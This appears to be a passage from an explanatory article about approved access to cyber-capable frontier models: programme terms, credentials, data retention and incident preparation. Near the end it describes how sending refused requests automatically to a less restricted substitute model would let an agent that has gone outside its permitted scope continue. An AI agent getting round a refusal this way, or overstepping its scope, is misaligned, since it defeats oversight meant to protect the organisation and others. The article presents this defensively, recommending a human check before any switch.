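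Anthropic's billing rules suggest that false positives are more common in cybersecurity than in some other fields. Anthropic charges for biology blocks that arrive before any output, because it measures few false positives in that category, but it doesn't charge for cybersecurity blocks at the same stage. It publishes no false-positive rates alongside this rule, so the size of the difference is unknown.

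### Terms for products and customers

A company can use an ordinary approval if it builds an agent for its own security team, but it usually needs another approval if it sells the agent's work.

In October 2026, Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program covered work on an organisation's own code, products and infrastructure. Anthropic was also taking applications for managed services, in which the approved company's staff operate the model and the customer receives only finished work, such as a report or a patch. It was not yet reviewing customer-facing products, though companies could register their interest.

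The terms had changed by early December. Anthropic now accepts applications at the Defense Access level for what it calls constrained products, provided that data retention is on. Customers can use these products but can't direct the model or see its raw output. A scanner that returns a finished patch could qualify, but Anthropic still has no route for products like a security assistant that answers customers' typed questions.

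Each product or service needs separate approval, and Anthropic aims to decide in about a week. Serving customers without approval is grounds for removal from the programme. Independent bug hunting under a company's published rules counts as internal use, but testing the same company when it is a paying client counts as external use.

OpenAI bars customers from passing trusted access on to their own customers, whether by resale or inside a product. Companies that want to serve others must use its partner programme. According to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026), approved partners can use the models in products and services, but only the partner has access to the models themselves. OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network* describes product integrations with "bounded" workflows and selected outputs, and says that applying does not guarantee admission or model access.

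A penetration-testing firm therefore needs its client to authorise the test and the model's developer to allow the firm to provide the service with its model. OpenAI's onboarding rules exclude security services sold to outside customers, even when the client has authorised the test.

### Credentials and retained data

An unattended agent needs credentials that work all night without giving a thief lasting access. From 15 December, Anthropic's Defense Access won't allow API keys, even ones that expire within a week. Anthropic recommends workload identity federation, in which software proves its identity through the platform it runs on and receives short-lived credentials. Agents that still use API keys after the deadline may stop for a reason unrelated to the content of any request.

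User limits can cause a similar surprise. If an organisation exceeds the user limit for Red Team or Specialized Access, which counts organisation administrators, every workspace loses its approved access until the number falls back within the limit. Adding one colleague could therefore interrupt agents that several other teams are running.

OpenAI requires companies to enforce single sign-on wherever they use Daybreak Red. By default, it accepts API requests to GPT-6 Cyber only from network addresses that the customer has listed in advance. An agent that moves to a different server during an emergency may fail only because its new address isn't listed.

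Data retention can be a larger obstacle because incident logs may contain passwords and customers' personal information. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that the company introduced 30-day retention because sophisticated misuse can be spread over many sessions and accounts, and checking each exchange and then deleting it immediately would miss those patterns. This is a good reason to keep data, but retention also gives a security team another copy of its most sensitive material to worry about.

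Anthropic requires data retention for everyone in its verification programme, except for internal work by organisations with an exemption for Fable or Mythos. Its planned alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, lets customers store monitoring data in their own cloud accounts. Automated systems look for serious misuse and send warnings to the customer, so no Anthropic employee has to read the material. Anthropic hoped to make this widely available in the autumn of 2026, but its programme terms in early December still described general availability as yet to come.

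OpenAI approves zero data retention separately from trusted access. Its earlier safety systems for zero-retention customers assessed each interaction individually. In August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) announced a preview of Private Safety Processing, which looks for risks across several interactions while keeping zero retention in place. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) says OpenAI receives only a narrowly defined safety signal from its systems. Projects that combine zero retention with GPT-6 Cyber generally have to use Private Safety Processing.

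### Preparing before an incident

A security team that arranges access early won't have to wait for approval during a break-in. Applying requires some paperwork, changes to the team's login systems and, in most cases, agreement to data retention. A team that regularly investigates break-ins should usually apply early, unless the retention rules conflict with its legal duties.

Approved users can still lose access. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw it at its own discretion. OpenAI has removed it from some individual Daybreak Blue users because of a technical error in its verification process, then apologised and asked them to apply again. Anyone in that group who was relying on Daybreak Blue during an incident would have needed another model or a person ready to take over.

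Whether a substitute model is good enough depends on the task. Cisco Talos argues that open-weight models have closed most of the reasoning gap with frontier models. Even so, a somewhat weaker model may be able to put log entries in order, as GLM-5.2 did for Hugging Face, but miss a subtle flaw that a frontier model would find. A team can check this beforehand by giving both models an old incident it has already explained.

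To keep their logs confidential, teams may prefer a substitute model on their own servers, as Hugging Face did. A second hosted model is cheaper to prepare but gives another company access to the logs. Teams should decide with their lawyers whether to allow this before an emergency, because during one they will be under pressure to send everything to whichever service responds.

Oversight is the strongest reason not to switch models automatically after a refusal. Anthropic monitors for stolen credentials and destructive agents as well as malicious customers, and a privately run model lacks this monitoring. Some refusals are also correct: if an agent has gone outside its permitted scope, a system that sends every refused request to a less restricted model will help it continue. Talos accepts that such models need safeguards, but wants the organisation using them to be in control. That means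 applying the same scope, permissions and logging to the substitute, and having a person check why the first model stopped before the second one starts.

That person can decide quickly only if the agent hands over a usable record. It should include the evidence the agent collected, the actions it took, the exact step where it stopped and the areas it has not yet examined. During a break-in, the analyst can then continue from that step by hand while someone else checks the team's access or contacts the provider.
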